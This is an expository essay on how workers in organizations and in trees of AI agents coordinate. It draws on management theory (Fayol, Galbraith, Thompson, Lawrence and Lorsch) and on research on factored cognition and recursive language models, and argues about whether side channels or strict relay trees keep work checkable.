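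Chow and colleagues asked 248 office workers to imagine doing various tasks, with or without AI, and to rate whether they would then want a colleague's feedback. The workers were less inclined to seek feedback when they imagined using AI, especially for brainstorming. They were more inclined to seek it if the AI conversation took place in a workspace that colleagues could see. Whether the AI had access to the company's internal documents made no clear difference. The effect on real behavior may be quite different, because the workers were reporting intentions in imagined situations and people who distrusted AI could not take part.

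It isn't clear that the lost conversations were valuable. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad to hear fewer questions from junior colleagues, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. A chatbot can also spare experts routine interruptions. But TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* relays the concern that even a correct chatbot answer lacks the knowledge of the organization that a colleague would add.

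Both can be right, depending on the question. Another Anthropic employee depended on the team 80 percent less than before, but still went to colleagues for the remaining 20 percent and called it "crucial". A good AI system could answer many of the questions Blau's agents asked about regulations, but it could answer A2's question about the dates only if it could see A1's work or ask A1.

### Overload, resistance and exclusion

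Informal ties can leave one person with too much to do. Krackhardt and Hanson describe a "bow tie", in which many people depend on a single employee but not on each other. That employee has a lot of power but is often torn between several groups, and work becomes slow and rigid. If the employee leaves, the groups may lose contact. A strict tree has the same problem because it puts every parent in the middle of a bow tie. One manager eased the problem by building a closer relationship with the central employee, who then no longer had to operate alone.

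Giving advice also takes time, and people do not always give it where it is most useful. The Manchester handlers helped less when many calls were coming in, which is reasonable, but also in the month of their performance review. They helped more just after a pay upgrade, when they had less reason to worry about their own figures. They communicated more when a crime was still in progress, so they did respond to the public's needs to some extent.

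The ties that help people meet a deadline can also help them block a change they dislike, or lead many of them to quit. Krackhardt's research at a bank where 80 percent of the tellers left showed that departures had less to do with the formal organization than with relationships to a few trusted colleagues. When one of these colleagues left, others followed. Managers who reorganize a department without knowing about such ties may lose far more people than they planned to. Workers in a strict question tree could hardly pose this risk, because they disappear after one question and the loyalties behind it take time to develop.

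Exclusion can arise without anyone intending it. The Advisory Board Company reproduces a map of everyday workplace gossip in which a minority group has few ties to the majority, and warns that this can affect promotions because managers tend to choose people they know. In Manchester, sharing a room reduced the time taken to assign an officer by 1.6 percentage points more when the handler and operator were of the same gender, a large difference given that the average reduction was only about 2 percent.

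In another of the bank branches that Krackhardt and Hanson studied, employees who worked on Saturdays and at quiet times had become almost a separate branch. They missed the staff meetings, which took place in the mornings, and rarely saw the manager. Customers complained that they were indifferent and even rude. The manager did not know that the two groups existed until he saw the map. He moved the meetings, mixed the groups in training courses and had people cover each other's shifts, and customer satisfaction improved over six months. As he spent more time with the neglected group, he learned things about customers and procedures that he had not known when making earlier decisions.

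## The case for designed sideways links: liaison roles, teams and matrix structures

The bank manager did not wait for his two groups of employees to find each other, and many organizational theorists would approve. They agree with Barnard that people on different branches of a hierarchy often need to deal with each other directly, but they think someone in charge should decide who does so and about what.

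### Fayol's bridge

Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer who ran a large company, published his principles of management in 1916. Two of them describe a strict hierarchy in which each employee takes orders from only one superior, and an unbroken "scalar chain" of superiors runs from the top to the lowest ranks. But Fayol did not want every message to follow the chain. According to Reshef's *Henri Fayol*, he thought it was an error to leave the line of authority needlessly, but a greater error to follow it when doing so harmed the business.

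Fayol pictured a company as two ladders that meet at A, the head of the company. B, C, D, E and F are below A on one ladder, and L, M, N, O and P are below A on the other. If F has a question for P, the message goes up five steps to A and down five more, passing through nine people. P's reply takes another ten steps. With a direct link, which Fayol called a gangplank or bridge, the question and the reply take one step each.

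F and P may use the bridge only if their superiors, E and O, have given permission, and they must promptly tell E and O what they have agreed. These two reports bring the total to four messages, compared with 20 along the chain. If F and P cannot agree, or a superior withdraws approval, the matter goes back to the chain. The need for permission is the main difference from the wiring room at Hawthorne, where the men traded jobs without the company's consent.

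The bridge saves more messages the further apart two people are. If both stand *d* levels below their closest common boss, a question and its reply take 4*d* messages along the chain. With the bridge, the question, the reply and two reports make four messages at any distance. For siblings, *d* is 1 and both routes take four messages, but the bridge still saves their parent the work of passing messages on.

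Fayol was reacting to a real problem. HRM Guide describes hierarchies in which departments could communicate only through their department heads, so each department's work grew rapidly as items went up and down the chain.

### How exceptions overload a hierarchy

Fayol's bridge handles one conversation at a time. Jay Galbraith, an organization theorist, gave a more general account of when a hierarchy needs such links in his 1974 article *Organization Design: An Information Processing View*. He defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. The greater the uncertainty, the more people have to find out and decide while the work is under way. His argument then runs as follows:

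1. Rules tell people what to do in situations that somebody foresaw, so they hardly need to communicate.
2. When a situation falls outside the rules, employees treat it as an exception and ask their boss.
3. If too many exceptions arise, managers set targets and let employees choose how to meet them.
4. If the work is so uncertain that the targets themselves keep changing, exceptions flow upward again and the managers cannot keep up.

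Suppose a manager has ten subordinates who each bring her two exceptions a day, and each exception takes 15 minutes. She spends five hours a day on them. If the exceptions double, they take ten hours and a queue forms, even though nobody is working any worse. Mintzberg warns in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979) that managers often make such a situation worse. When they see mistakes below them, they take over more decisions, which they have neither the time nor the knowledge to make well.

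Galbraith saw four solutions, each with a drawback. An organization can add slack, such as later deadlines or bigger stocks, so that fewer surprises need a decision, but this takes time and money. It can also create self-contained tasks by giving each group all the specialists it needs for one product. Most problems then stay inside the group, especially if the work is what the economist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, with only weak links between its parts. But the groups may duplicate each other's equipment, and specialists lose touch with others in their field.

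Slack and self-contained tasks reduce how much information has to travel. Galbraith's other two options increase how much the organization can handle. Vertical information systems, such as computers and assistants, bring more information to the people in charge, who may still be unable to absorb it. Mintzberg repeats Simon's example of the US State Department, which received and sent an estimated 15 million words a month. It bought computers that could take in 1,200 lines of cable messages a minute, while the old teletypes handled 100 words a minute. Simon called this a faith in "more water as an antidote to drowning", since the officials could read no faster than before.

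The remaining option is lateral relations, which let people who already have the information make decisions together at their own level. They take up managers' time. Galbraith added that an organization that chooses none of the options will miss its deadlines or overspend, and so end up with slack anyway.

### The ladder of lateral relations

Galbraith ranked lateral relations from those that take the fewest resources to those that take the most, and advised organizations to go only as far up the list as their uncertainty requires. The table combines his list with Mintzberg's similar one.

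| Device | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Two people with a shared problem settle it themselves | A little of their time |
| Liaison role | One person handles the contacts between two departments | Much of one person's job |
| Task force | People from several departments solve one problem, then disband | Time away from their usual work |
| Team or standing committee | People from several departments meet regularly | Permanent meeting time |
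| Integrating manager | A manager reconciles departments without having authority over their staff | A new post that is hard to fill |
| Matrix structure | Two managers share equal authority over the same people | Roughly twice as many managers, and more conflict |

An organization that adopts an elaborate link between departments usually keeps the simpler ones too. At Boeing, for instance, a standing committee for aircraft wings brought together engineering, production control, manufacturing and quality control. Its members could still phone each other between meetings.

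The job of an integrating manager shows why a company might want more than a messenger. Mintzberg borrows Leonard Sayles's example of Ellen Fisher, a product manager who has to introduce a new soap by September 1. If she succeeds, the sales department can win a large chain store whose contract with another supplier is about to expire. Market research wants to test the soap in two cities first, which would take too long. Manufacturing does not want to promise such a large order by that date, because new products disrupt its schedule. Fisher has to work out which of these objections are serious and which her colleagues could drop. She cannot give orders to any of the departments, so she has to persuade them.

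Companies can give such a manager increasing amounts of power. They may let her approve budgets that the departments have drawn up, or let her draw up the budgets for the departments to approve. In the strongest form of the role, she controls the money and pays the departments for their work.

Integrating managers can also fix problems caused by self-contained tasks. Galbraith describes a data-processing department that organized its staff by project. It delivered on time, but the technical quality of its projects was poor, morale was low, and many programmers left. The department kept the project groups and added two managers, one for systems analysts and one for programmers, who looked after people's skills and decided with the project managers who would work where. Mintzberg makes the more general point that no single way of grouping people can contain all the dependencies among them.

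### Three kinds of dependence

Galbraith's theory starts from how uncertain the work is. James Thompson's book *Organizations in Action* (1967) had started from how jobs depend on each other, and it matches each kind of dependence to a way of coordinating:

- In pooled dependence, people contribute to the same result without using each other's work. A1's list of cancellations and B2's figure for vehicle costs both go into the report on the bus company, but neither worker needs the other's answer. Common rules are enough.
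- In sequential dependence, one person's output is another's input, as when A2 counts the cancellations that A1 has listed. This calls for a plan or schedule.
- In reciprocal dependence, each person's output affects the other's. If B2 counts the mechanics' wages as a vehicle cost, B3 has to leave them out of the staff costs, and vice versa. Thompson thought this required mutual adjustment, in which the people involved keep adapting to each other as they work.

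Mutual adjustment takes the most effort, so Thompson expected organizations to group reciprocally dependent jobs together first. He also thought that most dependence was pooled or sequential. If he was right, a designer needs only a few sideways links, where reciprocal dependence remains between groups.

In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) uses a theorem from distributed computing to make Thompson's scheme more precise. A task is monotonic if new information can add to earlier conclusions but never overturn them. A task can produce correct results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Ju proves that pooled tasks are monotonic, and that sequential tasks are too if messages arrive in the right order. Some reciprocal tasks are monotonic and others are not. Two people who add titles to the same reading list cannot invalidate each other's work, but two people who spend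 from the same budget can.

Ju classified 65 common business workflows and found that 48 were monotonic. The other 17, or 26 percent, need coordination, and all of them involved sharing out something limited, such as money or staff. An organization that coordinates every task equally therefore wastes some of its effort. If *f* is the share of tasks that need coordination, and a coordinated task costs *c* times as much as an uncoordinated one, the avoidable share of total spending is (1 − *f*)(*c* − 1)/*c*. With *f* at 0.26 and *c* between 2.3 and 4.4, this is 42 to 57 percent. These are upper limits, because most organizations already coordinate some tasks more than others. The classification also depends on how the work is divided: when Ju reclassified ten of the workflows under different but reasonable assumptions, three changed category.

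Ju took the values of *c* from simulations in which language-model agents did ten tasks with and without coordination. On the four tasks that involved limited resources, no uncoordinated run produced a valid result with any of the three models. Coordination mostly fixed this, but used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

This is good evidence that some work needs coordination, but it does not show that workers need to talk to each other. In the coordinated runs, an orchestrator assigned the work, passed results between agents and settled conflicts, much as a parent could in a strict tree. The parent can sometimes prevent a conflict too. If P2 tells B3 to count the mechanics' wages and B2 to leave them out, the two no longer need to adjust to each other.

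Ju's theorem also doesn't cover the failure that misled P1. A2 received A1's list in the right order, as the theorem requires, but still misread the dates. One simulated task, escalating customer complaints, needed only the right order, yet two of the models got it right in just 60 and 70 percent of uncoordinated runs.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) also applies Thompson's ideas to AI agents. In its example, an employee has to find the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread among a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and several other sources, and some of them conflict. Of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, only 118 were presented as covering any such organizational difficulty, and work with colleagues was almost absent. High scores on most benchmarks are therefore weak evidence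 that agents can manage reciprocal dependence.

### Do organizations that match links to work do better?

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch tested the idea in a study published in 1967. They surveyed and interviewed managers at ten companies: six in plastics, two in packaged food and two in containers. They measured how much each company's departments differed in formality, goals, time horizons and ways of dealing with people, which they called differentiation. They then compared differentiation with how well the departments worked together and how well the company performed.

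Lawrence and Lorsch concluded that the more a company's departments differ, the more effort it has to put into connecting them. In plastics, where products and technology changed quickly, the most successful company scored 10.7 for differentiation between departments. The most successful food company scored 8.0, and the most successful container company, in the most stable of the three industries, scored 5.7. The plastics company had an integration department and permanent teams drawn from several departments. The food company relied on individual integrators and temporary teams, while managers in the container company coordinated through the hierarchy and direct contact. Lawrence and Lorsch's work helped found the contingency school, which, as Talking About Organizations explains, holds that no single structure is best for every organization.

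The study supports the idea of a ladder, but not very strongly. It has only one top performer in each industry, and three companies would line up in the expected order by chance one time in six. The industries also differed in many ways besides uncertainty.

Andrew Van de Ven, André Delbecq and Richard Koenig avoided that problem in 1976 by comparing 197 work units inside one large employment agency. Van de Ven and Delbecq had already found in *A Task Contingent Model Of Work-Unit Structure* (1974) that units differed in structure according to how difficult and variable their tasks were. In the 1976 study, the researchers examined how the units coordinated, distinguishing impersonal methods, such as plans and rules, from contacts between individuals and from group meetings.

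*Coordinating Knowledge Work in Multi-Team Programs* (Dingsøyr, Moe and Seim, 2018) summarizes the results. Units with more uncertain tasks used fewer plans and rules, and more meetings and sideways contacts. Units whose members depended more on each other relied more on personal contact, especially between individuals. Larger units used rules and hierarchy more, but held no fewer group meetings. This fits Galbraith's account well. However, the study doesn't show whether these practices worked, and units with uncertain tasks might have held too many meetings.

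Daft and Lengel (1986) add to Galbraith's account by arguing that people sometimes lack information, but at other times have it and interpret it in conflicting ways, a condition they call equivocality. More data does not solve that problem, and people may have to talk until they agree on what the question means. For example, A1 and A3 might disagree on whether a bus that turned back halfway counts as a cancellation, and a longer list of journeys would not settle the matter.

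Dingsøyr and colleagues studied a more recent case, a Norwegian software program that ran from 2008 to 2012 and had 12 development teams and 175 people at its peak. The teams used far more ways of coordinating than handbooks recommend, relied heavily on meetings and personal contact, and changed their methods over time. The researchers chose the program because practitioners considered it a success, and interviewed its members only after it had ended, so the case cannot show that these ways of coordinating caused the success.

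Deliberately designed links can also work badly. Many large software projects hold a "Scrum of Scrums", a meeting at which each team sends someone to report to the others. Dingsøyr and colleagues cite research in which these meetings did not coordinate the teams satisfactorily, while meetings about a specific feature or site worked better. According to *Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination* (2024), Siggelkow and Rivkin (2005) found in computer simulations that sideways communication improved performance on complex tasks more than any other method did, but that using a liaison could slow decisions and reduce performance in the long run.

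### The trouble with two bosses

A matrix structure breaks Fayol's rule that each employee should have one superior. At the American retailer J. C. Penney, for example, store and regional managers were responsible for serving local customers, while merchandise managers chose and bought the furniture or clothing for all the stores. The two groups reported up separate lines, had roughly equal power and were supposed to negotiate their differences.

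Mintzberg draws on a 1976 review by Kenneth Knight for the main problems with matrix structures. People with two bosses may receive conflicting demands, be unsure what is expected of them, and have too many meetings. Managers quarrel over credit and blame. They also need to stay equally powerful, because if one comes to dominate, the company returns to an ordinary hierarchy. But if equally powerful managers don't cooperate, they overload top management with disputes, which is the problem lateral relations were meant to solve. Administration also costs more, because more information has to reach more people.

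Sayles replied that the alternatives to a matrix are often worse. He argued that managers in many large companies already depend on so many colleagues outside their own line that an ordinary organization chart hides the real conflicts. A matrix brings the negotiations into the open and gives both sides the standing to negotiate. Galbraith remarked that almost everyone grows up under dual authority in a family.

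The family comparison doesn't help much, since many children learn to play one parent off against the other. Sayles's point is better, but it applies only where two demands are equally important and neither manager can settle them alone. Mintzberg similarly considers the matrix very effective for new activities and complicated dependencies, but unsuitable for people who need security and stability.

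An AI worker can receive incompatible instructions even if it doesn't suffer from stress. Ought's rule that a worker should return whatever is most helpful to the agent that created it doesn't tell a worker with two parents what to return when they need different things.

### Which links the six workers need

A1 and A2 need none of the devices on Galbraith's ladder if P1 thinks of the date format in advance. If P1 overlooks it, direct contact is the right device, provided that both tell P1 what they agreed. A liaison or a team would be a waste, because A1 and A2 have one small point to settle and already share a parent. For the same reason, P1 could relay the question with almost as little effort as direct contact takes.

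Fayol's bridge suits A3 and B1 better, because they need to agree on the routes. By relay, a question and its reply take eight messages and pass through R twice. If P1 and P2 authorize a bridge, the exchange takes two messages and two reports. P1 and P2 could arrange the bridge before the work starts, because P2's question to B1 already refers to routes that somebody in the other branch has to find. Some systems of language-model agents similarly combine an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

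A more elaborate device would make sense only if the two branches had more to discuss. If a dozen workers on each side needed the same route numbers, a liaison could keep the list and answer everyone's questions. If the council wanted to drop routes that were both unreliable and expensive, the workers might need a task force, since each new cost figure could change which routes were worth examining. A matrix, in which A3 answered to both P1 and P2, would create all the problems of having two bosses just to share one list.

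R could also have avoided the link by dividing the question differently. If P1 and P2 had each taken half of the routes and examined both reliability and cost, everyone who needed a given route number would have been under the same parent. But P1 and P2 would then have had to agree on what counts as a cancellation, which P1 could settle alone in the original division.

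## The case that a tree can carry sideways messages through parents

Galbraith ranked direct contact as the way to settle a shared problem that uses the fewest resources. One can accept this and still argue that a question tree doesn't need direct contact, because parents can pass messages on. If parents can relay every message, banning side channels slows the tree but doesn't reduce the range of questions it can answer. Ought's taxonomy gives the most detailed account of how this could work, starting from a basic question tree and adding one mechanism at a time.

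### What Ought adds to the basic tree

In the basic tree, everything workers pass on has to fit into a question or an answer. Ought points out that such a tree can't even sort a list with a million items, because nobody could get the list to the first worker.

Pointers remove that limit. When the sender puts square brackets around part of a message, the recipient sees only a label in its place, which it can open or pass on. P1 could therefore ask A2 "How many dates in [A1's list] fall between January and March?" without reading any of the dates.

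Unlike basic HCH, Christiano's "strong HCH" lets the parent keep a pointer to the child and send it follow-up messages. Ought calls this internal dialog. Each message produces a reply and a pointer to the child's new state, and the old state remains available. If P1 has asked A1 three questions, it can go back to the A1 that had heard only the first one and ask something else.

P1 can include a pointer to A1 in its question to A2, and A2 could then ask A1 about the dates. This does less than a side channel would, because A2's message creates a new version of A1 that reports to A2, as a child would. The A1 that works for P1 never sees the conversation, so if A2 finds a mistake in the list, A2 still has to tell P1.

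Corrections can also spread without any conversation. A worker's workspace is the page that shows its question, its subquestions and their answers. Ought suggests keeping every workspace open after its worker has replied, so that later workers can improve it. Suppose someone revisits A1's workspace and writes out the months in words. The system marks P1's workspace as stale, meaning somebody has to look at it again. The worker who does so updates the question to A2, which makes A2's workspace stale too. The next worker there counts again and gets the right answer, which is one.

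The last relevant mechanism is reflection, a command that turns the whole tree into data that a worker can examine by asking subquestions. If the data include the worker's ancestors (its parent, its parent's parent and so on), A2 can look up why P1 wants the count instead of asking P1. It might also come across A1's workspace and see that the bus company's log gave the first date as "Monday 10 February".

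However, a large tree is hard to examine when each worker sees only a small part of it. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a proposal for a practical system, leaves open whether trees will need reflection before they are big enough to do it. If they do, it concludes, "we are in trouble".

The proposal includes pointers and persistent workspaces from the start and postpones reflection, but it leaves out internal dialog. Ought thought dialog would be awkward to combine with edits, and that it "doesn't seem to buy much if pointers to data are available". Workers with only a few minutes can't learn much that they don't write down, so reading their notes is almost as good as asking them.

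This was a designer's best guess about follow-up messages in general, but the reasoning also applies to messages between siblings. If A1 has written down how it formats dates, A2 can learn as much from a pointer to A1's workspace as from a conversation. The reasoning is weaker when A1 has noticed something it didn't think worth recording but would have mentioned if asked.

### How A1 and A2 can talk through P1

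Suppose A1 has found the four cancellations and realizes that someone could misread its dates. With follow-up messages, the exchange goes like this:

1. A1 returns a partial answer to P1, consisting of the list and a question: will whoever uses these dates read the day first or the month first?
2. P1 opens A2 and passes on the question.
3. A2 replies to P1 that it reads the month first.
4. P1 reopens A1 and passes on the reply.

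A1 then rewrites 10/02/2025 as 02/10/2025, changes the other three dates the same way and returns the list. P1 sends it to A2, who correctly counts one cancellation between January and March. The question and its reply take four messages, compared with two over a side channel.

The same procedure works for any two workers and any number of messages, with each worker continuing from its own workspace. A tree without follow-up messages can do this too, if P1 creates a new worker and gives it A1's question, A1's partial answer and A2's reply.

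People would lose something in the process, because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind. Ought planned to accept this loss and have different people continue from the same workspace. Language models suit the procedure better because most of the information they have about a conversation is in its text, so a new copy given the same text can continue from almost the same position.

### Why a tree can compute anything, and what that costs

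A tree with pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can. It can do this by having its workers imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each worker reads the current symbol, follows a rule for what to write and which way to move, and hands the next step to another worker. The tape can be a chain of pointers in which each cell leads to its neighbors, so no worker has to see more than a tiny part of it.

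Ought checked this in late 2018 with a prototype that stored people's answers and reused them. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by answering questions about them. The software could then use the stored answers to evaluate every later expression by itself.

The strongest argument that relays are enough is that a tree with pointers is universal, meaning it can eventually solve any problem a computer can. No arrangement of workers can compute more than that, so a side channel can't help the tree solve any problem it couldn't eventually solve without one.

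Two further results support this. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked how hard a problem various proposals could solve if the trained models were perfect and a human could do any calculation whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the question. He revised his results in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. If workers exchange only plain text, HCH can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, and if they can also use pointers, it can solve every problem that a computer can solve at all. Hubinger calls the version with pointers strong HCH, but his proof uses only pointers to text and no follow-up messages, which fits Ought's view that dialog adds little.

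Yang, Srebro and Li prove something similar in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) for language models that can read only a limited amount of text at a time. Their recursive model can call a fresh copy of itself, which sees only its subtask and returns only its answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a stack of pages, with only the top page readable. Recursion lets a model that can read *S* tokens at once solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in *S*. A model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence would need a context exponentially long in *S* to solve the same problems.

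Yang, Srebro and Li also considered more elaborate recursive systems, which can process contexts and direct the work in any way the designer likes. None of them can solve problems that the plain version can't. If a designer could build a side channel in such a system, it would be convenient but wouldn't let the system solve any additional problems.

These proofs don't account for how much work the computations would require. A computer can run a billion simple steps in about a second, but workers who took ten seconds per step would need more than 300 years of labor. Ought explicitly set aside the question of how to reduce the number of workers because it wanted to know what a tree could do in theory. It also acknowledged that each additional call is another chance for something to go wrong. The recursive model of Yang, Srebro and Li may need an exponentially deep stack of calls and may repeat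 the same subtask many times unless it stores earlier answers.

If universality showed that nobody needs side channels, it would also show that nobody needs a tree. Ought observes that a series of workers who take turns and leave each other notes is universal too, provided that they have pointers.

A commenter on Hubinger's post raised the related objection that complexity theory describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, but people have fixed limits. The commenter could solve small cases of a logic problem that is hard in general, but could not multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy by the theory's standards.

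Computing power also doesn't give a worker a fact that it hasn't received. Yang, Srebro and Li make this point about a detail hidden in a long document, where recursion helps only once some call has read the relevant passage. Even if A2 reasoned perfectly, it couldn't tell from A1's list alone whether 03/04/2025 is in March or April.

### Counting the hops

A more practical test is to count the hops each message takes, where a hop is a message between a parent and its child. Sending one message for each of the four dependencies in the bus example takes 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 10 hops through the tree, compared with four direct messages. If each message needs a reply, the totals are 20 and eight.

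In a balanced tree, all the workers at the bottom are *d* levels below the root. If two of them are in different main branches, a message between them takes 2*d* hops and passes through 2*d* − 1 other workers. Most pairs at the bottom are this far apart. They make up nine of the 15 pairs in the bus example, and about 90 percent if every parent has ten children.

A sensible parent keeps closely related questions together, so dependencies don't fall between random pairs of questions. In the bus example, only one of the four dependencies crosses the root. The average message may therefore travel only a short distance, even in a very deep tree.

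Extra hops may not matter much if messages are quick and take little effort, but every intermediary may leave something out. The table assumes that each one keeps a necessary detail with probability 0.95, a figure chosen only for illustration. It also assumes that intermediaries make mistakes independently and that nobody checks the result.

| Levels up to the closest common boss | Hops | Intermediaries | Chance that the detail survives |
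|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A1 and A2) | 2 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 (A3 and B1) | 4 | 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 70% |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 38% |

Even in the small bus example, the four messages pass through intermediaries six times in total, so the chance that all of them arrive with their details intact is only about 74 percent. The parents also have to spend time on messages they don't need.

### Forwarding the original

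A pointer avoids much of this loss because intermediaries don't have to put the message into their own words. A3 returns a list of the worst routes, and P1 includes a pointer to that list in its report to R. R puts the pointer into its question to P2, and P2 puts it into its question to B1. B1 opens it and sees exactly what A3 wrote. The message still takes four hops, but nobody along the way has a chance to drop a route or mix up two numbers.

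Intermediaries still have to forward the pointer, but they will do so only if they think somebody needs it. This is easy with the route list, because P2 can't ask about the cost of the worst routes without saying which routes they are. But suppose A1 mentions in its notes that it counted buses that turned back halfway as cancellations. A3 needs to know this, or it may rank the routes by a different standard. P1 may see the remark as clutter and leave it out of the question to A3, even though a pointer would have carried it unchanged.

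P1 could avoid that decision by including pointers to all the earlier workspaces with every question. This would be almost no work for P1, but the recipients would have to decide what to open. They could open everything in a small tree, but in a large one the reading might use up their 15 minutes.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought ran into this problem when it asked people to continue each other's work from written notes. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe the experiment in *Solving math problems by relay*. From September to November 2018, volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of math problems that usually require a computer program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared notes document and a code editor. Then a new player who had not seen the earlier work took over.

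The 103 players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Some of the failures may just reflect a lack of time. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. An even split would have given each problem 72 minutes, but the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players.

The main obstacle on the problem with the longest chain was a bug in one line of the program, rather than a lack of time. Forty-one players worked on the problem for almost seven hours in total and made substantial progress, but it was so complex that nobody found the bug in ten minutes. A1's dates could mislead a successor in a similar way, because someone who sees a tidy list has no obvious reason to doubt it.

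One player recalled in a comment on Goldhaber and Evans's post that some documents were ten pages long and had no clear next step, so reading them could take the whole turn. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task. On one problem, the next step was to write a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the rest. Players also began to label their notes so that others could see what to skip, and some used their turns to tidy the document and list what to do next.

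The experiment suggests that written handoffs are hard for inexperienced people, even when the notes contain everything their predecessors knew. It is much weaker evidence against relays, because Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and Ought acknowledged that some players couldn't have solved the problems by themselves either. No one tested whether players did better if they could question the person before them. The players also formed a chain in which each inherited the whole problem, whereas a worker in a tree should receive only a small part of it.

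Ought tried actual trees in the same period. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of seven to ten people split up questions, mostly from the reading section of the SAT, an American college admissions test. In most sessions they had 90 seconds for each workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of these questions with more time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

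However, the participants in these trees had a side channel. In one session that Ought describes, they met in a chat to discuss strategy and problems. They also proposed norms during the experiments, such as whether workers should return time they couldn't use well. Ought concluded that shared norms matter a lot, although the participants did not yet follow them consistently. Such norms apply across questions, like an agreed date format. In a strict tree, the designer would have to supply them in advance, or parents would have to repeat them in their questions.

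### Language models that call themselves

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a working software system that uses recursion with pointers to handle prompts too long for a language model to read. The system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session. At first, the model receives only basic information about the prompt, such as its length and a short extract. It then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends questions about them to further copies of the model or to a smaller model, and stores the answers in other variables.

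Like Ought's pointers, the variables let the model at the top pass on a text without reading it. The copies never send each other messages, but the code can put one copy's answer into a question for another. In an example from the model's instructions, the code sends a question about each section of a book in turn, and the question about the last section includes information gathered from the earlier calls.

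Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 and with Qwen3-Coder, an open model. One test, OOLONG, requires a model to classify almost every line of a long text and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs is harder because the answer depends on almost every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100 at different depths of recursion. At depth 0, the model has the Python session but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call them, and at greater depths the models it calls can also call models.

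| Setup | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On the pairs test, much of the improvement came from the Python session itself. Further levels of helpers improved GPT-5's results a lot further. Qwen3-Coder did worse on both tests at depths 2 and 3 than at depth 1. It often made syntax errors in its code, and at greater depths its helpers also wrote code with syntax errors.

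The average cost was similar to that of other methods, but a few runs were far more expensive. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues told it not to overuse helpers. The system was also slow because each call had to finish before the next one began. Trees in general don't require this, since independent calls could run at the same time.

In most of these tests the helpers could work separately, like A1 and B2 in the bus example. A better test of relays is LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent of them alone and 50.6 percent with the recursive system. The results varied widely by subject. The score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 percent in chess, but fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 percent in computer science.

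Zhang and colleagues then gave the system hints on how to split the problems. It built a graph of the parts, solved them one by one with calls, and passed the results along the graph. The overall score rose to 65.6 percent, and the system beat GPT-5.2 alone in every subject, including mathematics (32.0 percent) and computer science (46.0 percent).

This is good evidence that a strict tree can handle dependent questions by relay. It doesn't show whether side channels would have added anything, because no version of the system let the helpers write to each other. The researchers also supplied the hints. In the bus example, P1 would have no hint that A2 needs A1's date format and would have to work that out itself.

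## The case that a strict tree keeps the work checkable

Relays are slower than direct messages, and they fail if a parent doesn't notice that two of its children need to talk. Some defenders of the strict tree accept these drawbacks because they care more about whether anyone can check the tree's answers than about how much it can do.

### What a checker has to read

In a strict tree, a worker's answer depends only on its question, its children's answers and any data it opens through a pointer. A checker can therefore judge one worker at a time by asking whether its answer would be right if its children's answers were right. Workers at the bottom have no children, so the checker compares their answers with the data. If those answers are correct and every parent combined its children's answers properly, the root's answer is correct too. The bus example needs nine checks, one for each worker.

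Each check stays the same length as the tree grows. With ten children per parent, a checker reads one question, ten subquestions, their ten answers and the parent's own answer. Several people can check different workers at the same time. An auditor who can't check all of a million workers can check a thousand chosen at random and estimate how many of the million made mistakes.

Suppose A2 messages A1 directly to ask for month-first dates, and A1 changes 10/02/2025 to 02/10/2025. A checker who knows only A1's question and the bus company's log would find a cancellation on 10 February in the log but read the date in the list as 2 October, and might mark A1's answer wrong. The table shows how the amount the checker has to read grows.

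| Messages between A1 and A2 | What a checker needs to judge A1's answer |
|---|---|
| None | P1's question, the company's log and A1's list |
| One request from A2 | Also the request, and enough about the list's other users to know whether A1 should have agreed |
| Several messages each way | Also every message and draft, in the right order |

Exchanges can also make two answers depend on each other. Suppose A1 sends A2 a draft list with a question mark next to a bus on 14 March. A2 includes that bus in its count. A1 sees the count, takes it as confirmation and removes the question mark. The list and the count now agree, but neither worker has gone back to the log. This can't happen in a basic tree, because A1 has finished before A2 receives the list.

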